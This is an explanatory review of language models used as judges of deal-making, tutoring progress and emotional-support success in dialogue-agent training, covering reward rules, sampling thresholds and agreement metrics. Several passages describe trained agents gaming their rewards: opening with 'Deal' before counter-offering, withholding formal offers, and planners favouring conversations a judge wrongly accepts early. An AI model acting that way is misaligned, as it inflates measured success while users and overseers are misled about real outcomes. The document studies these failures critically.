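# Language models as judges of goal completion in dialogue: detecting deals, grading progress and the reliability of the scores

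## Dialogue agents, goals and rewards: the background

A task-oriented dialogue agent is a program that converses with someone to get a particular thing done, such as selling a television, rebooking a flight or teaching a phrase of Italian. *CIMA* (Stasaski, Kao and Hearst, 2020) describes chit-chat systems as only having to keep people interested. A task-oriented agent, by contrast, can succeed or fail, and anyone who trains or tests one has to determine which happened in each conversation.

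Since about 2023 many researchers have put that question to a second language model. They show it the conversation, ask whether the parties struck a deal or how far the student has come, and turn the answer into a number. A judge is a model prompted for this job but not specially trained for it. Its verdict is the answer it picks from a fixed list of options. A trained reward model, by contrast, is one that developers have fitted to human preference data so that it outputs a score. Some papers also call a prompted judge a "reward model".

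*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a conversation about a used television. The seller lists it at $275, and the buyer has a private target of $192. The buyer says $275 is a little high for a ten-year-old television and offers $150. The seller comes down to $245, with free delivery if the buyer lives close enough. The buyer asks for $225 with delivery. The seller writes, "Okay, that sounds like a deal!" and the buyer thanks them.

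Any person can see that these two have agreed, but a computer could not reliably tell from simple cues. The word "deal" can also appear in a counter-offer, as when a buyer elsewhere in the same collection promises the seller a deal if a couple of movies come with the DVD player. Checking for a price that both sides have named would miss this agreement, because the seller never repeats the figure 225. The thanks are weak evidence, since people also thank each other when they give up.

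In this case, ordinary code can detect the deal without guesswork. The conversation has two more lines, in which the seller enters a formal offer of 225 dollars and the buyer enters a formal acceptance. This is a deal in the strict sense, because one party has made an offer and the other has accepted it on the same terms.

### Policies, rewards and returns

The part of an agent that chooses the next move, and that training changes, is its policy. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of taking action a when the conversation so far is s. An action can be a whole move, such as proposing 225 dollars, or a single word. One conversation from greeting to end makes one episode. After an action the agent may receive a reward, which is just a number, and the return from turn t onwards adds up the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1):

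Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

In bargaining, nearly all of this sum usually comes from one number at the very end.

Policy-gradient training uses the return to adjust the policy. The agent holds a conversation, the return comes in, and the policy's weights θ move a small step:

θ ← θ + η · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Rₜ − b)

Here η is the step size and b is a baseline, often the average return so far. The gradient term points in the direction that makes an action more probable. If the conversation went better than the baseline, the bracket is positive and the actions in it become more likely; if it went worse, they become less likely. This assigns credit crudely, because a pointless remark in a conversation that ended in a good sale gets much the same push as the offer that brought about the sale. It takes many episodes for training to distinguish the two.

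Group-relative training, which is common with large language models, uses a group of attempts at the same prompt as the baseline. The agent might negotiate over the same television four times, and each attempt is then judged relative to the group. The usual method subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, so scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four attempts score 1, they all become 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. If all four fail but one is mistakenly scored 1, that attempt becomes about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then reinforces the wrongly scored failure more strongly than it would reinforce a real success in a group with two successes and two failures.

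Both methods can use a score from any source. Training raises whatever score it is given, which can lead to reward hacking, where the agent increases the measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted to measure.

### Outcomes by formal action

Two negotiation datasets from before large language models were scored without interpreting any language. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the older one, a set of 5,808 conversations in which two crowdworkers divide a handful of books, hats and balls. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but the players value the items differently and neither sees the other's values. They chat freely until one of them marks that they have agreed, and then each separately enters the division they think they settled on. If the entries conflict, both score zero. Players can also walk away after ten turns, which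 also scores zero. The crowdworkers reached agreement in 80.1% of conversations.

The trained agents played by the same rules. A neural network first learned to imitate the human players, then bargained against a fixed copy of that imitator and updated its weights by policy gradient. Each word it produced received credit γ^(T−t)·(r − μ), where r is the agent's points, μ is the running average of points, and T − t is the number of words that follow in the dialogue. With γ at 0.95, a word twenty places before the end received a little over a third of the last word's credit.

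These agents developed a habit of opening messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such openings tend to come at the end of the human conversations, where partners rarely haggle further, so the agents learned to predict acceptance after them. The game rewarded this tactic only if both sides then entered the same division, whereas a program that scanned the text for "deal" would have rewarded it immediately.

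The second dataset is CraigslistBargain, which the television example comes from. He et al. took 1,402 real adverts from Craigslist and collected 6,682 conversations between crowdworkers playing buyer and seller. Either party can enter a price at any time, the other accepts or rejects it, and either can quit. The reward can be calculated directly from these recorded actions. For a self-interested agent, the buyer's utility is 1 at the buyer's target price, the seller's is 1 at the listing price, and both are zero halfway between. The halfway price for the television is $233.50, so the sale at $225 is worth about +0.2 to the buyer and −0.2 to the seller. Ending without a deal gives a reward of −1. Two other versions of the reward favoured a fair split and a long conversation, respectively.

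A formal record did not make the resulting agents good negotiators. The agent that chose among formal moves and was trained for utility learned to insist on its price, because the simulated partner gave in after a few turns. Real people got annoyed, and only 22% of its conversations with them reached agreement, compared with 91% of conversations between two people. The agent rewarded for conversation length tended to hold back its formal offer even after the two sides had agreed in words. During those turns, a judge reading the text could have declared success although the record showed no agreement and the game was still running.

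### How free-text agents lose the record

The formal ending remained in use for a few years. In *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (2019), which coached human sellers on the same task, one party still submitted the price and the other accepted or rejected it. *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling* (2020) relabelled the dataset with fifteen kinds of move, and kept accept, reject and quit as moves that end the dialogue and contain no text.

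Then large language models took over both roles. A model that plays the buyer from a written prompt produces only sentences, unless its designer gives it a formal way to make and accept offers. That would be easy to add, but many designers have not done so. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023), by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, describes a planner that picks a strategy for a language model to put into words. They kept eleven negotiation strategies but dropped the four terminal acts, so a prompted model decides whether the talk has ended in a deal. *Planning with Diffusion Models for Target-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2025) likewise gives the finished conversation to a "moderator" model.

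Other goals never had a formal act to mark their completion. Deng and colleagues contrast booking-style tasks, where the system either provides a suitable item or does not, with tutoring and counselling, where the outcome is learning or relief and is "rather subjective". For relief, the closest substitute for a formal act is to ask the person whether they feel better.

### Five test beds

Research on judges often reuses the same few test beds, which differ greatly in how much of an outcome they record. Among the older ones, CraigslistBargain has the fullest record, but only for its human conversations. When Deng and colleagues train by reinforcement learning, they take only the advert and the two target prices from it and generate new conversations, so the recorded offers and acceptances no longer apply.

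ESConv is a collection of emotional support conversations. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, had crowdworkers talk to a trained supporter about a problem and rate the intensity of their own distress from 1 to 5 before and after. Support counts as effective if the rating falls. A fall of at least one point was also one of the criteria for a high-quality conversation, so the collection leans towards conversations that helped. For examples of failure, *ESC-Skills* (2026) draws on a separate set of 196 conversations. The dataset had 330 citations by June 2025, according to *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026). When a language model plays the help-seeker, no person can give the distress rating.

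In CIMA, crowdworkers who know no Italian play students and translate short English phrases into Italian, such as one describing a cat next to a pink box. Other crowdworkers play the tutor, with vocabulary and grammar notes to help them. Because each exercise has a known correct answer, Stasaski and colleagues could count the turns a student needed to produce it, which averaged 3.65 for the harder set of phrases.

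*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) covers a broader range of social situations, with 90 scenarios and 40 characters built with the help of GPT-4. Each role-player gets a private goal. In one scenario, one player wants to buy an antique chair for 80 dollars and the other wants to sell it for 90. Afterwards, people or GPT-4 score each player's goal completion from 0 to 10, based on the conversation alone.

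τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark for retail, airline and telecom agents, is at the other end. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) connects each agent to a database. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools and can, for instance, switch off airplane mode on a mock phone. A telecom task counts as a success when small test functions find the right final state, such as a working connection. In the retail and airline tasks, rules check both the final database and whether the agent passed on the required information, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026).

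### The first prompted judges

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of using a prompted language model's answer as the reward for a reinforcement-learning agent. The aim was to let users say what they wanted in words instead of writing a reward function. The prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (a few examples or a phrase), the episode written out as text, and a question asking whether the episode meets the objective. A short program searches the reply for "Yes" or "No" and converts it to 1 or 0. If it finds neither, training skips the episode. The judge was a version of GPT-3.

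The negotiation experiment used the game of books, hats and balls, and GPT-3 judged whether an agent had bargained in the requested style. A stubborn agent repeats one proposal, a competitive agent ends up with more points than its partner, a push-over ends up with fewer, and a versatile agent never makes the same proposal twice. The prompt contained three example negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short explanation, but did not define the style. Averaged over the four styles, GPT-3's labels were right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a small supervised network given the same three examples. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels then showed the requested style in 80% of tests, compared with 33% for agents trained on the network's labels and 84% for agents trained on the true reward.

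Kwon and colleagues found that, given three examples, a supervised network needed hundreds more to match the language model, so using the language model saves labelling. The explanations in the prompt mattered most. For the stubborn style, accuracy was 97% with the original prompt and 91% with synonyms for "stubborn", but it fell to an average of 79% when the researchers changed or removed the explanations. In a pilot, ten people each chose a style and labelled their own examples. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the resulting agents 3.72 for fit, and agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed 1.56. The pilot was small, and agents trained on reversed labels are an easy baseline to beat.

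The judge's task was also easier than in most later set-ups. The agents exchanged formal moves, such as "propose" with a list of items, instead of sentences. GPT-3 did not decide whether a deal existed, because the players still entered their final selections and the game compared them.

In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023), two language models haggle in free text over a balloon, with the seller opening at 20 dollars and the buyer at 10. After the game, a third model, the critic, writes three suggestions for one of the players, who then plays again with the suggestions and the old transcript in its prompt. The critic gives no score, and the models' weights stay fixed. Over 500 games, the average price rose from 16.26 to 17.03 dollars for a GPT-3.5 seller and from 15.40 to 16.98 for a Claude v1.3 seller.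 Suggestions picked at random from a list of ten written by the researchers did about as well (16.83 and 16.89). Over five rounds, most of the models raised their selling price, but fewer of their games ended in a deal.

All those figures depend on knowing which games ended in a deal, so the researchers added a fourth model, a moderator that read the latest four rounds and classified the game as ongoing, deal or no deal. Its prompt was the only one they had to tune by hand, because players agreed or broke off in "very diverse expressions". At first the moderator seemed better at recognising deals than failures to agree, so they kept adding its mistakes to the prompt as corrected examples until it was right about 90% of the time when checked by hand. If some of the remaining mistakes were failed negotiations classified as deals, hard bargaining broke down more often than the published curves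 show. The price gains may well be real despite that error rate, but they are not large, at a dollar or so on a balloon.

### Measuring agreement with the truth

Accuracy alone does not always show that a judge is useless, as with the versatile style in Kwon and colleagues' experiment. About 70% of the negotiations during training were not versatile, and the supervised network answered "no" 96% of the time, which brought its accuracy close to GPT-3's. But an agent that almost never receives a "yes" has little to learn from, and the agent trained on these labels did clearly worse than the one trained on GPT-3's.

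Several standard measures separate the kinds of error. Take an invented case in which a judge reads 100 negotiations, and the formal record has a deal in 40 of them:

| | Deal on record | No deal on record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "deal" | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Verdict "no deal" | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real deals that the judge identifies, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of failures that it correctly rejects, here 48 of 60, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of failures that it accepts as successes, here the remaining 12 of 60, or 20%. False positives are the dangerous errors in training because each one rewards the agent for a deal it never made.

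F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of "deal" verdicts that are correct (36 of 48, or 75%). Here F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), which comes to 0.82. The calculation does not use the 48 correct rejections.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement expected by chance. The judge and the record agree in 84 of the 100 cases, but two raters who said "deal" at random 48% and 40% of the time would agree in 0.48 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.60 = 50.4% of cases. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.68. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Variants of kappa are not interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues report 0.503 among SOTOPIA's human raters, but this is Randolph's kappa, which computes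 chance agreement as if every answer were equally likely.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when a judge gives a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a judge can have an excellent AUROC and still produce bad verdicts if the threshold for success is in the wrong place.

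Some of these measures also change with the agent's success rate, even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the judge in the table grades 100 conversations from a worse agent that closes only 10 deals, it finds 9 of the deals and wrongly accepts 18 of the 90 failures. Accuracy hardly changes, at 81%, but precision drops from 75% to 33% and kappa from 0.68 to 0.40. The success rate according to the judge is 27%, but the true rate is 10%.

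## From a model's verdict to a numerical reward

Kwon and colleagues could turn their judge's reply directly into a 1 or a 0, but this approach has two problems. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same judge may answer "yes" to a conversation one time and "no" the next. A yes or no also gives no credit to a tutor whose student has got half of the sentence right. Deng and colleagues addressed both problems in their 2023 planner, PPDPP (Plug-and-Play Dialogue Policy Planner). Many later planners for bargaining, tutoring and emotional support reuse their procedure, some with the original prompts.

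### The procedure, turn by turn

Four models take part, and training changes only the planner, a copy of RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019. The planner reads the conversation so far and chooses one of the eleven strategies for bargaining, eight for emotional support or five for tutoring. Each strategy comes with a stock instruction, such as "Please disagree with the proposed price." A copy of gpt-3.5-turbo, playing the buyer, therapist or teacher, writes one short sentence that follows the instruction. Another copy replies as the seller, patient or student. Both copies run at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, so the same conversation should always get the same reply.

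After each exchange, another copy of gpt-3.5-turbo acts as the judge, reading the conversation and answering a multiple-choice question. For emotional support, the four possible answers are that the patient feels worse, feels the same, feels better, or no longer has the problem ("solved"). A lookup table converts these to −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Tutoring has four levels with the same numbers, from −1 for a wrong translation to 1 for a fully correct one. Bargaining has only two answers, no deal (−1) and deal (+1).

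The program asks the question l times and averages the numbers:

vₜ = (1/l) · Σᵢ M(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the judge's i-th answer after turn t, and M is the lookup table. Deng and colleagues sample ten answers at a temperature of 1.1, which makes the sampling slightly more random than it would be with the model's own probabilities. At temperature 0, all ten answers would be the same.

The program compares this average with a threshold ε to decide whether the conversation has reached its goal. The threshold is 0.5 for emotional support and 1.0 for tutoring and bargaining. A conversation that gets there ends as a success, and one that has not got there after eight turns ends as a failure. The average also supplies the reward:

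rₜ = vₜ if the conversation ends at turn t, and rₜ = −0.1 if it goes on

In bargaining, the one exception is that a deal earns the sale-to-list ratio, which is 0 at the seller's target price and 1 at the buyer's. For the television in the previous section, with a seller's target of $275 and a buyer's target of $192, a sale at $225 earns (275 − 225) / (275 − 192) = 0.60. The 0.1 penalty for an unfinished turn is equivalent to $8.30, so another round of haggling is worthwhile only if it lowers the price by more than that.

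The per-turn penalty adds up quickly in emotional support too. If the judge accepts a conversation after two turns with an average score of 0.55, the rewards sum to 0.45. If it accepts one with the same average after seven turns, they sum to −0.05. The discount factor of 0.999 makes almost no difference over so few turns.

A failed conversation also receives vₜ, so near misses get partial credit. A support conversation that runs out of turns with nine answers of "better" and one of "same" gets 0.4, not far below the narrowest success. Taken literally, the rule can oddly make a failed negotiation worth more than a deal. With nine answers of "deal" and one of "no deal" at the eighth turn, the failure gets 0.8, which is more than the buyer would get for closing at $225.

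After each of 1,000 conversations, policy-gradient training adjusts the planner. The trained planner works without the judge, but the judge is still used in testing to decide which conversations count towards the success rate.

### What the thresholds demand

With scores of +1 and −1, the average can be 1.0 only if all ten answers are "deal". A single "no deal" lowers it to 0.8. If a judge recognises a real deal 95% of the time, independently on each sample, it will accept the deal with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even at 99% per sample it accepts only 90% of real deals, and it would need to be right 99.5% of the time to accept 95% of them.

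Requiring all ten answers to be "deal" almost eliminates random false alarms. A judge that answers "deal" to a failed negotiation half the time will do so ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries. If the judge misses a real deal, it reads the conversation again after the next turn. A judge that recognizes a deal 95% of the time has an 84% chance of accepting it by the second reading if the parties go on agreeing, though the extra turn lowers the reward by 0.1. A deal missed at the eighth turn counts as a failure because there is no second reading. In tutoring, all ten answers must also agree that the student translated the whole sentence correctly.

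Emotional support is much more lenient. Nine answers of "better" and one of "solved" average (9 × 0.5 + 1) / 10 = 0.55, which is over the threshold of 0.5. The full wording of the "better" option begins with "No", since the question is whether the therapist has solved the problem, so a conversation can count as solved even when nine of the ten answers are no. It takes two answers of "solved" to bring the average back to 0.5 after one of "same", and three after one of "worse".

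In emotional support, ten answers of "better" average exactly 0.5, which is the threshold for success. Deng and colleagues describe the rule inconsistently, since their main text accepts an average equal to the threshold but their appendix requires a higher one. Under the main text's rule, the ten answers count as a success even though each is a form of "no". The appendix's rule cannot have applied to bargaining or tutoring, where the threshold is 1.0, because no average can exceed 1.0 and every conversation would have failed. For emotional support, either rule is possible.

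The worked example in the appendix also has a mistake. It lists four answers ("better", "solved", "better", "better") but averages five numbers, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, to get 0.7. The list is missing a second "solved". The four listed answers average 0.625, so the conversation passes either way.

The leniency grows with repetition. If a patient feels better but still has the problem, a judge might correctly answer "better" 90% of the time and wrongly answer "solved" 10% of the time. Under the stricter rule, the chance of at least one "solved" in ten samples is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The judge reads the conversation after every turn, so the chance that it wrongly ends the conversation as a success within three turns is 96%. Drawing ten samples therefore makes a chance error more likely to produce a false success here, although it has the opposite effect in bargaining.

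### Sampling noise and repeated errors

Deng and colleagues took the idea of repeated sampling from self-consistency, a technique that has a model reason through a problem several times and takes the most common final answer. Their judge has less to gain from repeated sampling because it must reply with one of the fixed sentences and writes out no reasoning, so its ten samples have few ways to differ.

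The average estimates the judge's typical answer to this conversation. Its spread falls with the square root of l, the number of samples, so an average of ten answers has about a third of the spread of a single answer. If the typical answer is wrong, taking more samples does not correct the error.

Two hypothetical judges each wrongly answer "deal" to about 20% of failed negotiations when asked once, but the unanimity rule helps one far more than the other. The first errs at random, with the same 20% chance on every failed negotiation, and the rule reduces its false positives to about one in ten million. The second is right about most conversations but misreads one type of counter-offer, which occurs in a fifth of the failures. It answers "deal" 99% of the time in those conversations and gives ten wrong answers in a row on 90% of them, so the rule only lowers its false positive rate from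 20% to 18%. An agent in training could also learn to produce that type of counter-offer.

Raising the temperature does little to correct such errors. If a choice depends on a single word and the judge's odds for "deal" are 99 to 1 at temperature 1, they are still about 65 to 1 at 1.1. Ten identical answers may therefore be no stronger confirmation than one.

### Ten samples against one

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of sampling on training by varying only the reward. A judge with ten samples always decided when a conversation had ended, while the reward came from either ten answers or one. The test sets contained 188 bargaining cases, 130 support cases from ESConv and 113 translation exercises from CIMA, so the published success rates correspond to the following counts:

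| | Bargaining: mean sale-to-list ratio | ESConv: successes | CIMA: successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.228 | 95 of 130 | 90 of 113 |
| Reward from one answer | 0.262 | 108 of 130 | 90 of 113 |
| Reward from ten answers | 0.338 | 110 of 130 | 95 of 113 |

Using ten answers instead of one had the clearest effect on price, where most of the gain from reinforcement learning appeared only with ten. In emotional support, the difference was two conversations, which could easily be chance. In tutoring, training on single answers did not change the success rate, although the exercises took slightly fewer turns (3.29 instead of 3.41).

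Deng and colleagues attribute the improvement to finer-grained rewards, since an average can take many more values than a single answer. This explanation fits emotional support best, where sampling made little difference to success. In tutoring, a conversation succeeds only if all ten sampled answers are perfect, so every success earns exactly 1.0 and only failures receive graded scores. In bargaining, even a single answer gives a price, which is already fine-grained. A simpler explanation for those two tasks is that a single answer is sometimes wrong, so a good conversation can receive a bad score or the wrong price during training.

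Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on ESConv from 0.7308 to 0.8462 and cut the average length from 5.24 turns to 4.56. On CIMA, success rose from 0.7965 to 0.8407 and length fell from 3.41 turns to 3.03. In both cases the starting point was a planner that had only learned to imitate the strategies in human conversations. This was a weak baseline for emotional support, because gpt-3.5-turbo without any planner succeeded more often, in 100 of the 130 cases. The planner did almost as well when trained with reinforcement learning alone, reaching 0.8384 on ESConv and 0.8230 on CIMA.

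The test sets are small, and the gain on ESConv is better supported than the gain on CIMA. If the test cases are independent, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points on both tasks. The 11.5-point gain on ESConv is a little over twice that. The 4.4-point gain on CIMA, which amounts to five exercises, is smaller than the standard error and may be due to chance.

These figures date from 2023 and come from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo that is far weaker than current models. The same model, with the same prompts, produced the rewards in training and judged success in testing. A higher success rate therefore shows that the planner learned to produce conversations that this judge accepts, not necessarily that the simulated patients were better off.

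Deng and colleagues also asked three people to compare conversations from ESConv. Overall, the raters preferred PPDPP to each of three prompting methods, by 30% to 11% in the clearest case and 29% to 22% in the closest, with the rest ties. But they found one of those methods more comforting than PPDPP. None of the comparisons was with PPDPP before reinforcement learning, so they are not direct evidence that training on the judge's scores helped.

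### Later planners and their changes to the rule

*Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses most of the same procedure for TRIP, a planner that estimates what the other party wants and trains against forty simulated users with different personalities. GPT-3.5 again decides whether there is a deal. The reward for a deal is again the sale-to-list ratio, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The paper also repeats the earlier paper's error in the printed formula for updating the planner, a minus sign that would make successful moves less likely if taken literally.

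TRIP scores every failure −1, so a near miss no longer gets partial credit. It also adds a new task, persuading someone to give to charity. For this task, Zhang and colleagues have the model that plays the potential donor state its own willingness to give, instead of using a separate judge. This means no third model has to infer the donor's state of mind, but theverdict then depends entirely on how readily the simulated donor gives in.

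*Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) builds on PPDPP with a planner called DPDP, which keeps PPDPP's prompts, judge model and ten samples. For emotional support, DPDP lowers the score for "better" from 0.5 to 0.1. It also adds a tree search, which tries out possible continuations of the conversation before a move and uses the judge's scores to choose among them. With the search running at every turn, DPDP succeeded in 129 of the 130 ESConv cases, after 2.13 turns on average.

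He and colleagues question this result. They write that the judge misread the patients' state and ended treatment too early, and that nobody's problems are likely to go away in two turns. They report a similar problem with PPDPP and point out that the bias affects the rewards in training as well as the final scores. A search guided by the judge's scores will favor conversations that the judge accepts early, for whatever reason. Their human comparison with PPDPP covered only the version of DPDP without the search, so it does not support the figure of 129 out of 130.

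Largely the same team set a higher threshold in LDPP, which learns its strategies from recorded conversations instead of using a list drawn up by experts. In *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*, He, Liao and colleagues (2024) have the judge score each turn of the recordings, so training requires no simulated user, although testing still does. They keep the ten samples and the score of 0.1 for "better", but a conversation's average score must now exceed 0.6. They describe this as a change from 0.1 in PPDPP, but Deng and colleagues give 0.5. Perhaps the team had lowered the threshold along with the score for "better" when it reimplemented PPDPP.

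The discrepancy matters because, if Deng and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.1 with their own scores, seven answers of "better" and three of "same" would have been enough to reach it. The next table shows the result of each rule for the same ten answers. In the middle column, the score for "better" and the threshold are both assumed to be 0.1.

| Ten answers | "Better" 0.5, threshold 0.5 | "Better" 0.1, threshold 0.1 | "Better" 0.1, threshold 0.6 |
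|---|---|---|---|
| 10 better | 0.50, borderline | 0.10, borderline | 0.10, fails |
| 9 better, 1 solved | 0.55, passes | 0.19, passes | 0.19, fails |
| 8 better, 1 solved, 1 same | 0.45, fails | 0.13, passes | 0.13, fails |
| 5 better, 5 solved | 0.75, passes | 0.55, passes | 0.55, fails |
| 4 better, 6 solved | 0.80, passes | 0.64, passes | 0.64, passes |

LDPP's rule thus requires at least six answers of "solved", which is closer to what most readers would mean by success. The judge in the earlier example answers "solved" 10% of the time for a patient who merely feels better. Under this rule, it would pass that patient at a single reading about once in 7,000 tries instead of 65% of the time.

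LDPP's stricter rule did not visibly lower success rates. Without a planner, ChatGPT succeeded in 76.2% of the ESConv cases under LDPP's rule and in 76.9% under PPDPP's. But LDPP allows ten turns instead of eight, and the conversations averaged 6.5 turns instead of 5.1. Part of that increase comes from the higher limit, because failed conversations run longer. The rest would be consistent with a judge that accepts mostly the same conversations, but at a later turn.

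He and colleagues also found that success rates varied a good deal, so they introduced a "soft" success rate, the average of the final scores without any threshold. The two measures can rank systems differently. On the charity task, PPDPP had a higher success rate than a small language model without a planner (74.5% against 63.0%) but a lower soft success rate (0.635 against 0.683). As a further precaution, they repeated the tests with a second version of gpt-3.5-turbo as judge. Two versions of one model probably share many errors, so a judge from another developer would have been a stronger check.

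Some of the newest systems no longer train a planner. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces NRPA-GD, which plays out whole conversations with a simulated user while deciding what to do. It keeps the best-scoring sequence of strategies so far, makes those strategies more likely, and plays again. A solved conversation scores 1, minus 0.001 per turn. That deduction is a hundredth of PPDPP's 0.1, but the search uses only which score is highest, so the shortest conversation judged solved always wins. A single mistaken "solved" after two turns would beat every genuine success that took longer. Wang and colleagues found bias in direct assessment by language models and added human comparisons for that reason.

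Its successor, *UP-NRPA*, keeps the end-of-conversation reward and gives the simulated users varied personalities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report success in all 130 ESConv cases, with either GPT-4o mini or Qwen2.5 14B as the underlying model. They compare this with PPDPP's 84.6% from 2023, which they list under Vicuna 13B, although Deng and colleagues obtained it with gpt-3.5-turbo. The gap reflects newer language models and different simulated users as well as a different planning method, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

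A success rate of 100% also cannot show further improvement. On ESConv, both the shallow and the deep version of UP-NRPA's search reach it, so their results differ only in the number of turns, 3.81 against 3.25 with GPT-4o mini. In DPDP, very short conversations were the sign that the judge was accepting patients too early.

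## Deciding whether a negotiation reached a deal

In bargaining, the judge must decide whether buyer and seller have agreed and, if so, at what price. A mistake about either directly affects training.

A deal is an offer that the other party accepts on the same terms. Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023), in *Negotiating with LLMs*, used nearly this definition when visitors to a public event haggled with ChatGPT over a used car. They counted a deal if one party agreed to the other's last offer. About 60% of the 41 negotiations ended in a deal. In roughly 20% the two sides agreed to stop, and in the remaining 20% the person broke off. The researchers could read all 41 transcripts themselves, but a training run produces a thousand conversations or more, so a program has to apply the definition.

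### Two balloons at $15

Deng and colleagues define a deal for their judge through two short examples in its prompt, both about a balloon, the product in Fu and colleagues' bargaining game. In one, the buyer suggests meeting in the middle at $15 and the seller answers, "Sure, let's meet at $15", for which the correct answer is a deal at $15. The correct answer is no deal in the other, where the buyer asks whether the seller can go any lower and the seller answers, "Alright, I can sell it to you for $15."

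Both of the seller's replies open with a word of agreement and name $15, so whether there is a deal depends on what the buyer said before. The buyer who suggested $15 made an offer, and the seller's "Sure" accepts it. The other buyer asked for a lower price without naming a figure, so "Alright" agrees only to go lower, and the $15 is a new offer that the buyer has yet to answer.

Neither example shows a buyer accepting the seller's price, although all three successful negotiations in the paper's appendix end that way. In one of them, over a mattress, the seller offers to "meet you halfway at 137.50". This is only an offer, but its wording is closer to the balloon deal than to the balloon offer. A judge that relied on phrasing would have ended the conversation there, with little harm in this case because the buyer accepted $137.50 in the next message.

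The examples also don't include a failed negotiation, and a verdict of "no deal" can mean either that talks have failed or that they are still going on. In another sample conversation about the same mattress, the buyer gives up in the fourth exchange. The program cannot register this, so the two models spend the remaining four exchanges thanking each other and saying goodbye, until they reach the turn limit. In training, most of these pleasantries would each reduce the policy's reward by 0.1.

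### Hard cases

Two examples cannot cover all the ways people partly agree. The lines in the table below are invented. The seller of the television from the first section has offered it for $225 and mentioned no other terms.

| Case | The buyer's line | Is it a deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional acceptance | "I'll take it for $225 if the picture looks fine when I come round." | Not until the seller agrees to the condition |
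| New term added while accepting | "Deal! $225, and you throw in the wall bracket." | No, this is a counter-offer |
| Agreement on price but not delivery | "$225 works. Can you drop it off, or do I need to hire a van?" | Only if delivery is a detail to arrange later |
| Talk that continues after an earlier acceptance | "See you Saturday, then. Does the remote take normal batteries?" | Yes, since the earlier acceptance |
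| Accepting one's own counter-offer | "How about $210? Accepted." | No, the seller has not answered |

Careful people could disagree about some of these cases. People often buy a used television on the condition that they can take a quick look at it first, and many would call that conditional acceptance a deal. Whoever writes the judge's prompt has to decide in advance how to label such cases. Otherwise the judge will apply its own criterion, which may vary from one conversation to the next.

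Whether the delivery case counts as a deal depends on what the parties were bargaining about. In the original television conversation, the buyer asked for $225 with delivery. If the seller had replied only that $225 was fine, a judge that checked only the price would have found a deal, but the buyer might still have had to pay for transport.

In Schneider and colleagues' car negotiations, some people kept chatting about delivery and the necessary documents after reaching a deal. In one conversation, which the researchers had themselves, the buyer "agrees" to receive both the car and $37,000. ChatGPT then announces a deal in which the buyer gets the car and pays $37,000. Both sides have declared their agreement and named the same figure, but each expects the other to pay. A detector that looks for an acceptance and a matching price would count this conversation as a deal.

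In another negotiation, the buyer proposes to pay in instalments. ChatGPT agrees, then says they can finalise the sale if the buyer agrees too. Under the definition, the deal is already complete, because the buyer made the proposal. A cautious judge might reasonably wait for the buyer's next message, which did confirm the purchase. The negotiation had also looked finished earlier, when ChatGPT said goodbye, but the buyer then asked to start again.

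### Accept, reject or continue

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) uses a detector that can recognise failed negotiations. Nine language models negotiate over real products, from electronic devices to houses, and each plays both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. After each round, GPT-4o reads the latest message from each side and classifies the buyer's as an acceptance, a rejection or a wish to continue. An acceptance or a rejection ends the negotiation. If neither has occurred after 30 rounds, the program records a rejection.

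GPT-4o extracts the price with a separate prompt. It is given only the seller's message and returns the current offer for the main product, leaving out extras such as a warranty. If the buyer accepts, this figure becomes the sale price.

The third option, a verdict of rejection, would have ended the mattress negotiation before the traders' long goodbye. It would also have ended the car negotiation that the buyer later reopened, so this verdict can stop a negotiation too early. The prompt also covers only half of the definition, since it asks only whether the buyer has accepted. When the seller accepts the buyer's figure, the program has to wait for the buyer to confirm.

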